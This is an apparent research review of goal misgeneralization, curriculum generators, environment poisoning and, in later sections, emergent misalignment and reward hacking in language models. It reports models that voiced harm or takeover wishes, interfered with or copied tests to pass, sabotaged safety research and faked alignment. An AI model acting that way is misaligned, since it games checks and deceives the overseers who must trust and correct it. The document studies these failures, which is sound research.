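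If someone reversed the trained mouse's controls in the cheese maze, so that choosing "left" moved it right, a network that reacts only to the current picture would walk away from the cheese forever. This suggests that it was following a fixed set of responses. But with normal controls, the same network may reach the cheese in thousands of mazes it has never seen. The case for a learned goal rests on this kind of success, because "it goes to the cheese" would then be the shortest and most useful description of what the network does.

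Some frozen networks can adapt. The protagonist in PAIRED has a memory, so it could in principle detect during an attempt that "left" moves it right, and compensate. It would then count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition for that kind of change, even though its weights had not changed. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained learner is an agent under their definition.

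MEG has a different weakness as a measure of learned goals. If the cheese is always in the corner, MEG gives "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" the same score. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that future research measure how well a goal predicts behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues' approach would require.

### Can the loop pursue something that neither part pursues?

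A system can act as if it had a goal that none of its components has. Kenton and colleagues give the example of actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is. Neither component has reward as its utility, but together they choose actions that bring more reward. The system's incentive to influence the reward appears when a diagram shows the actor and the critic as one agent, whereas a plausible but mistaken diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that there is no such incentive.

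PAIRED has a similar property. The adversary earns reward when the protagonist fails, and the protagonist earns reward by reducing regret on whatever mazes it receives. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training settles at a point where no network can do better by changing alone, and the adversary and antagonist can't do better by changing together. This robustness comes from the competition between the parts. Dennis and colleagues note that training may not reach such a point.

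The developers intended these benefits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a case in which a loop picks up an aim that its developers don't want. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes its own future data. For example, a news recommender might become more accurate by predicting readers' clicks better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

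Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and that it is also hidden if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with plenty of training and a large enough network. Many systems rely on incentives staying hidden without their developers realizing it. For instance, a learner that adjusts itself only to improve its current score never gets credit for making future problems easier.

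To find out when such incentives stop being hidden, they built two very simple tests. One is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and receives the following rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to ignore future rewards, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation is a sign that the learner is sacrificing present reward to improve its future situation.

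The other test is a prediction problem with two random targets that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round and so is easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept an extra error of about 0.25 now to remove a source of error later.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to tune learning algorithms automatically. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, learners often failed the tests, especially when the populations were large and the intervals were short.

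In the game, the outer loop compares learners by their reward in the last round of the interval. A learner that has been cooperating steadily earns 0 in that round, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though the inner algorithm pushes every learner towards defection. The reward table and the inner algorithm's instruction to ignore the future stayed the same throughout.

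Longer time scales are only part of the explanation, since some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single round. Another part is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this second explanation without an outer loop, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, so removing outer loops would not fully solve the problem.

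The researchers also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who see articles they like become more likely to return. Adding population-based training as an outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the experiment shows that the outer loop can amplify them but not how large they are for real readers.

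The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates several learners through several copies of the environment, so that each learner moves on before it can benefit from the changes it has made. In the game, a learner that cooperates gives the advantage to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer stands out when the outer loop compares the learners. Swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to that of the ordinary algorithms, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and an interval of one round. It did not work well in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other, but real groups of readers might.

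Kenton and colleagues later examined a different remedy in a thought experiment. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the incentive to influence users returns if developers build the model from past clicks, because a change in how users respond to recommendations then changes the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The original diagram left out this process.

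A generator is in a similar position to the recommender, because the levels it chooses now change the learner it will face later. PAIRED's adversary could achieve higher regret later if the protagonist never learned to handle long corridors. Its reward for a maze depends only on attempts at that maze, so this incentive is likely to stay hidden. But if a developer ran twenty copies of PAIRED and repeatedly kept the adversaries with the highest regret, this selection could favour adversaries whose mazes taught the protagonist least. This extrapolates from Krueger and colleagues' results, which concern predictors and a simple game, but it requires only the same kind of selection.

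People can also act as an outer loop. Dennis and colleagues tried various settings for PAIRED and kept those whose learners solved the longest mazes or did best on separate validation mazes. This selection favoured adversaries that taught the protagonist well, although the adversary's own reward came from the protagonist's failures. The measure developers select by can therefore matter as much as the generator's reward. VentureBeat reported that Enhanced POET, a later version of POET, records how many new environments it has created and eventually solved. This count measures progress, but it would become an objective for the whole loop if developers kept whichever versions had the highest count.

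### Is a generator in a simulator an agent only in a thin sense?

Even if PAIRED's adversary passes a formal test for agency, calling it an agent may be misleading. It can only place objects on a grid, and its reward depends only on what happens in simulated mazes. Kenton and colleagues say that their definition requires much less than some others, and cite an account by Richard Ngo in which goal-directed systems have self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. The adversary has little of this. Its early placements affect the regret measured when the maze is finished, so training can favour placements that increase its reward several steps later. But nothing in its design requires it to represent a plan, and its reward covers one maze at a time.

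MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the objection some support, because a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence. By this measure, a generator that can't affect the price of electricity has no goal-directedness towards that price, however well it designs mazes.

However, the generator can influence the protagonist, which may later be used outside the simulator. If a developer installs the trained network in a warehouse robot, the generator's past choices affect what happens in the warehouse, but only through the network. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate step as towards the later outcome. A generator that was steering the robot's behaviour in the warehouse would therefore have to be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the network, and researchers could look for that goal-directedness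 during training.

The objection is right about PAIRED as Dennis and colleagues built it, since nothing in its design suggests that the adversary pursues anything beyond regret on the current maze. But even thin agency can cause trouble, as when a replay generator follows a faulty estimate and wastes training on mastered levels. The agency is thin only because of design choices, such as what the generator observes and how far ahead its reward extends. Some of Krueger and colleagues' learners learned to act for the next round even though their reward covered only the current one.

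## If the success test never changes, can the choice of problems decide which goal is learned?

A generator with little agency and no control over the success test can still affect which goal the learner acquires through its choice of levels. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The network received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they then moved the coin to random places. The network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

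The success test was correct in every level, but in training it never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the network ran past it much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of each training level, which was enough for the network to collect coins anywhere in the level.

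Small variations don't always help this much. In a maze version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and gradually enlarged the region. This made the corner a less accurate guide to the cheese, but the network kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Success rates alone can hide this kind of failure, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the usual way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained network being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

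Researchers also need a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's path, that it is aiming for some goal or that it is following an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 for the goal explanation when a policy went efficiently to a target's old location. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

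### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned the CoinRun problem into a theory about levels. They compare an intended goal with a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same score on the training levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, *C*.

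A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing for "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". The earlier example with the cheese at the right-hand edge is distinguishing for any *C* below 0.991, the regret of a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there.

The definition requires only that at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly at the true goal. If walls seal off the corner, every policy scores zero for reaching it, so all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeking mouse might happen to reach the cheese and lose no reward.

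Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share after training. They focus mainly on cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one, as when the cheese is nearly always in the corner during training and nearly always elsewhere afterwards.

### What average reward permits

Random sampling trains the learner to earn a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels, where returns run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal as well as possible after training and falls short of the best achievable return by more than β*C*.

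To prove this, they construct a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, and it can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most the share of distinguishing levels:

$$V^{R}(\pi^{*};\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - V^{R}(\pi^{\text{proxy}};\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here π* is a policy that is best for the intended goal on every level, and Λ^Train is the training mixture.

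For example, suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the tolerated shortfall is 2%. Out of 10,000 mazes, 9,900 have the cheese in the corner and 100 have it elsewhere. Assume that every maze is solvable, that reaching the cheese gives a return of 1 however long it takes, and that a corner-seeking mouse never reaches cheese placed elsewhere. A cheese-seeking mouse then averages a return of 1, and a corner-seeking mouse averages 0.99. The 0.01 difference is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training may produce either mouse. If the cheese is always away from the corner after training, the cheese-seeking mouse still gets 1 and the corner-seeking mouse gets 0.

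Raising the share to 3% would rule out a mouse that always goes to the corner, because its shortfall would be 0.03. But training could still end with a mouse that goes to the cheese in 100 of the 300 distinguishing mazes and to the corner in the other 200, because its shortfall would be exactly 0.02. If the cheese were then always placed away from the corner, this mouse would reach it only a third of the time.

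The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely that is. With a 1% share and a 2% tolerance, the cheese-seeking mouse is also an acceptable result.

### What worst-case regret rules out

The second theorem concerns minimizing the learner's highest regret on any level, which PAIRED does in theory if its training settles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return on any mixture of the available levels is also within ε of the best achievable.

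A learner that sees the whole level can in principle play each level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret on any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

In the example, the corner-seeking mouse had an average shortfall of 0.01 in training. Its worst-case regret is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, because in at least one maze it could have reached the cheese and didn't. The worst-case regret stays at 1 even if such mazes make up only a millionth of the training mixture.

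Conversely, if a policy stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels, its worst-case regret is at most ε. Other training methods may produce such a policy in particular cases, but any method that guarantees this robustness also guarantees low worst-case regret. A generator that doesn't quite find the highest-regret levels weakens the guarantee gradually, because its shortfall adds to the learner's.

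The guarantee is weaker when the learner can't see everything. Suppose some levels have two doors with cheese behind one, the mouse gets only one try, and nothing shows which door is right. The best it can do is choose at random, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. A policy can then lose up to half the achievable return on levels where the cheese is in plain view without raising its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the bound, and they point to a refined objective that keeps reducing regret on the other levels.

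Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested generators that searched for levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. About 80% of the mazes these generators stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of the corner mazes they drew from. The learners didn't even become competent in ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner.

### Three small worlds

To compare practical methods with the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds where they could set the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture.

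| World | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

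The classifications are approximate. For instance, a few of the "distinguishing" mazes have no route to the cheese, and in Keys and Chests all the keys might lie on the best route between the chests.

The researchers compared random sampling with two regret-based generators, ACCEL and a version of Prioritised Level Replay. They tested each generator with two measures of regret. The *estimated* measure compares the learner's current return with the highest it has earned on that level, and the *exact* measure compares it with the best achievable return. In Keys and Chests, calculating the best achievable return meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level.

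Learners trained with distinguishing levels making up 0%, 0.001% to 10%, or 100% of their training, and were then tested on distinguishing levels. With random sampling, learners pursued the proxy goal when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and less than about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These learners were still competent. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they often reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

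The regret-based generators generally did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced learners that went for the cheese when only 1% of the underlying mixture was distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million mazes that ACCEL drew in a cheese world would have been distinguishing, but ACCEL could make more distinguishing mazes from these by changing the walls without moving the cheese.

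The regret-based methods need extra attempts to evaluate levels, so training took about 80 minutes in the cheese worlds instead of 40. To test whether random sampling just needed more time, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in Cheese on a Dish. With a share of 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped producing dish-seeking learners after 200 million steps, as expected from the first theorem if longer training lowers ε. But at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't make random sampling as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

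The clearest failure of a regret-based method came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. Its estimates depend on the learner having had at least one good attempt, which is less likely when a level has only three chests. Suppose a learner could open all three but usually opens one and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is zero, while its actual regret is about 2. Lucky high scores are more common in levels with ten chests, so a generator that relies on these estimates can favour levels that don't distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage because it could follow the faulty estimates further than simple replay could.

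Some failures remained even when average results were good. The researchers tested individual trained networks on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some networks went to the cheese in most positions but consistently failed in a few, which the researchers call blind spots.

### When the right levels or rewards are missing

The second theorem doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy goal in advance. This is a significant advantage, because developers who already knew that their mouse might learn to seek the corner could move the cheese and wouldn't need the theorem. But the theorem assumes that the generator can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them.

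The first assumption mattered in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. In their main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so it couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. If the original mixture contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL had none to multiply. When the researchers let it move the cheese anywhere, it filled its store with distinguishing mazes even when the original mixture contained none. The features a generator can change therefore affect which goals it can separate, as well as which success tests it can produce.

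The second assumption is harder to check. Developers are most likely to have tested their reward function in common situations, and distinguishing levels may be rare. Suppose a programming mistake makes the reward depend on the corner whenever the cheese is near the bottom edge. A mouse that goes to the cheese in those mazes would have high regret under the faulty reward, so a generator that favors high-regret levels would keep producing such mazes until the mouse went to the corner. The process that corrects a wrong goal when the reward is correct can therefore also teach the learner a mistake in the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

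### How much comes from the learner?

In the original CoinRun experiment, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the levels alone can't explain why the network learned the second goal. The explanation must include the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others that fit its training equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to win when they depend on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. For example, a learner comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys give it more frequent feedback.

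One of their maze experiments isolates this bias. They trained a network to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. Both colour and shape had identified the target in training, and nothing in the levels or the reward favoured either. The network went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also changed the bias while keeping the levels and the reward the same. In Cheese on a Dish, the main experiments used one input layer for the cheese but six identical layers for the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they reduced the six layers to one, all the methods became fairly robust, including random sampling with a low share of distinguishing levels. Adding layers made random sampling much more likely to produce dish-seeking learners.

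The 1% threshold for random sampling in that world therefore depends on the learner as well as the levels, and a different input format would have given a different threshold. The regret-based generators were much less sensitive to the number of layers. They found and repeated distinguishing levels at about the same rate regardless of that number, and this repetition was mostly enough to overcome the bias.

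The 2023 CoinRun experiment changed the learning algorithm instead. A standard network and a player trained with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) both received rewards only in levels with the coin at the right, but the ACE player went back for coins that the standard network left behind. This isn't a clean test of the algorithm, because ACE also kept learning in the test levels, without rewards, so it had information the standard network lacked about where else coins could appear.

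Different parts of one learner can even acquire different proxy goals from the same levels. The network in CoinRun included an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. If the actor had been heading for the place where the critic predicted the most reward, it would have stopped at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "move right" describes the actor better than "move to the wall".

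The experiments suggest that the levels determine which goals fit the rewards well enough to remain possible after training, and that the learner's bias affects which of those goals it acquires. When no levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the bias determines which of the two the learner acquires. When distinguishing levels are common, or a generator makes them common, the bias matters much less.

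### Can a teacher choose the policy?

None of these generators was designed to give the learner a particular unintended goal. A generator could produce a mouse that seeks the corner by always putting the cheese there, or one that seeks the bottom edge by always putting it along that edge, but only if the learner's bias favoured the location over the cheese. This method couldn't teach the mouse to avoid reachable cheese, because that behaviour would earn nothing in training. As long as the success test and the rules of the maze stay fixed, the generator can only teach behaviour that the test already rewards.

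Research on *policy teaching* considers teachers with more power. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) study a teacher who tries to influence an agent by adding rewards to some states. The agent still maximizes its total reward, but that total now includes the rewards the teacher added.

Suppose that reaching the cheese in the maze is worth 1 to a mouse, the corner is equally far away, and the attempt ends at whichever it reaches first. A teacher must add a reward of more than 1 at the corner to make the mouse go there. If the teacher can add at most 0.5, the mouse will still go to the cheese. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) is about a teacher who wants an agent to follow one particular policy and can provide only limited incentives. If the teacher knows the agent's reward function, finding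 the right incentives is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. This works because the value of any fixed policy increases in proportion to the rewards added along its path, so the requirement that the chosen policy be at least as good as every alternative becomes a list of linear inequalities.

Finding which policy the teacher should want is harder. Zhang and Parkes show that choosing incentives to maximize the teacher's benefit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also consider a teacher who doesn't know the agent's reward function and has to infer it from how the agent responds. For example, if an incentive of 0.5 at the corner doesn't attract the mouse, the teacher learns that the cheese is worth at least 0.5. In their experiments, the teacher generally found the best incentives within a few rounds.

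Research on *environment poisoning* treats the teacher as an attacker. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) let the attacker change the rewards, the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), or both, while keeping the changes small enough to be hard to notice. They study one victim that plans in an altered environment and another that learns from altered feedback as it acts. They give upper and lower bounds on how much the attacker must change, and conclude that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), has separate theorems for changing rewards and for changing dynamics. It contrasts both with reward shaping, in which a developer changes the rewards to speed up learning but deliberately keeps the best policy the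 same.

Attacks on the dynamics are the most relevant to a generator that can't change the success test. Suppose an attacker wants the mouse to go to the corner and adds a hidden chute from the corner to the cheese. If the chute is quicker than walking, going to the corner becomes the best way to reach the cheese, even though the reward for cheese hasn't changed. Even this method needs some differences in reward, because if every cell gave the same reward at every step, all policies would earn the same total under any dynamics.

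These results concern policies, which specify what to do in each state of a particular environment, so they don't determine what the mouse would do after someone removed the chute. A mouse that had learned to seek cheese might notice the change and walk straight to the cheese, while one that had learned to seek the corner would stay in the corner. The results also assume a learner that maximizes the reward in its environment. Rakhsha and colleagues define their victim this way, but trained networks may not fit the definition.

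### From behaviour to motivation

Alexander Turner argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these are usually computations about the world. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognize rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot need not represent the reward for this to happen, let alone value it. Turner therefore disputes the natural description of a well-trained mouse as wanting reward, with cheese as a means of getting it.

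Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that selecting for high reward need not produce such systems, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the target is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who value many other things.

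This is the CoinRun problem with a third candidate goal, the reward itself. A maze with the cheese away from the corner distinguishes cheese-seeking from corner-seeking, but not from reward-seeking. That would require a level where the mouse could get the reward without the cheese, for instance by tampering with the score. The cheese worlds contain no such levels, so a policy with zero regret on every maze could be pursuing either the cheese or the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem guarantees good behaviour in the levels the generator can produce, but it doesn't establish what a learner would do outside them.

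Turner limits his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards without learning a model of the world. These include the algorithm used in both CoinRun and the three grid worlds. He accepts that some algorithms will find a reward-maximizing policy if they try every action often enough, but argues that real-world systems won't explore like this. He also expects generally intelligent systems to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motivation.

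He also notes that the choice of problems might encourage reward-seeking. If a learner trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, training strengthens the computations specific to each task only some of the time. Computations about reward could be useful in every task, so they could be reinforced more consistently. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, because training selects equally for systems that just do the rewarded activities. The first person to reply to the essay is sceptical of the wider argument and points out that developers typically use these methods to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

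Looking inside a trained network can provide evidence that rewards and behaviour don't. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which Turner co-wrote, examines one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a junction between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so describing the mouse as simply corner-seeking would be wrong in most of these mazes.

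The researchers could predict the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line distance and number of steps from the junction to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the junction mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, although it would be irrelevant to a mouse planning the shortest route. The researchers conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's tendency to pursue it. Networks trained with the cheese in other regions mostly followed the same pattern.

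The researchers then looked for what in the network produced this behaviour. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, high activations appeared at the cheese's position. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, the cheese's position.

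When the researchers set a single activation out of 32,768, in one channel, to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone that the network represents a goal internally, because the maze stayed the same and only the network's internal record of the cheese changed. The researchers changed what the mouse pursued without choosing new training problems or adjusting the network's weights.

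But their control was limited. They measured it by the average probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen cell. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those rates, the mouse would follow a ten-move path without deviating only about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. The mouse was hardest to direct to cells far from the route to the top-right corner, so the location it had learned in training still influenced it. Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

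## Do training problems shape what language models go on to pursue?

When maze levels failed to separate two goals, the learner's bias determined which one it pursued. Language models have a different kind of bias, which comes from the enormous amount of text they have already learned from. Developers then often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a finished answer, which replaces the success test. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to give that answer.

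### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to coding requests that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means conduct or aims that the developers don't want.

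They also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports only that the educational framing removed most of the effect, and infers that the explanation must concern the intent behind the code. A programmer who hides a flaw from a client is probably malicious, but one who writes the same flaw for a security class is being helpful.

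The size of the effect depends on which questions are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%.

For their own test, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 sentence openings on subjects such as deception and self-preservation. Each model completed every opening three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. Given an opening about being betrayed by someone, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

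GPT-4o again became misaligned, with an increase of 13.4 percentage points on this test. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one run. The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the effect generally grew with size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets, but it found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

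The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, but it was not yet statistically significantly more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. It became misaligned later in training on the same dataset.

Some findings have turned out to depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few examples of good behaviour, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick recovery disappeared.

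### The same answers in a different frame

A developer can change the framing deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left a dataset's prompts and answers unchanged but added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) asking for the trait they didn't want the model to learn. They removed the instruction after training.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained in the ordinary way picked up both habits. One trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later replied in English to new prompts, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

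The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and the models still learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The meaning of the instruction mattered. One that described subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a nearly identical one that mentioned code without mentioning errors did not.

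Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment from harmless data. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave misaligned answers to other questions. A control dataset of popular tastes had no such effect. The "malicious" instruction reduced the misalignment here too.

Harmful content isn't sufficient either, at least when a model only reads it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put eight harmful texts in a model's prompt and then asked it unrelated questions. When the texts appeared as demonstrations of an assistant's answers, 32.4% of the model's scored answers were misaligned with finance texts and 33.8% with sport texts. When the same texts appeared as documents, the figures were 0.7% and 1.0%. This suggests that framing matters, but the model's weights never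 changed, so the experiment doesn't measure what training would have done.

Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still elicit misaligned answers from inoculated models, including a prompt that only described the kind of code the model writes. Models trained on the educational version of the insecure code behaved similarly, so Tan and colleagues regard the teaching context as a form of inoculation. The original control may therefore have confined the misalignment to fewer situations instead of preventing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that, in experiments on other traits, inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

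### When cheating earns the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts instead of copying demonstrated answers, and a flawed success test can reward the wrong attempts. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's production training. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation prompting prevented these behaviors most reliably.

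Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that the expected answers were wrong. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by interfering with the tests or copying the expected answers into its program. As in the Anthropic study, the system prompt contained hints about these tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have found them unaided.

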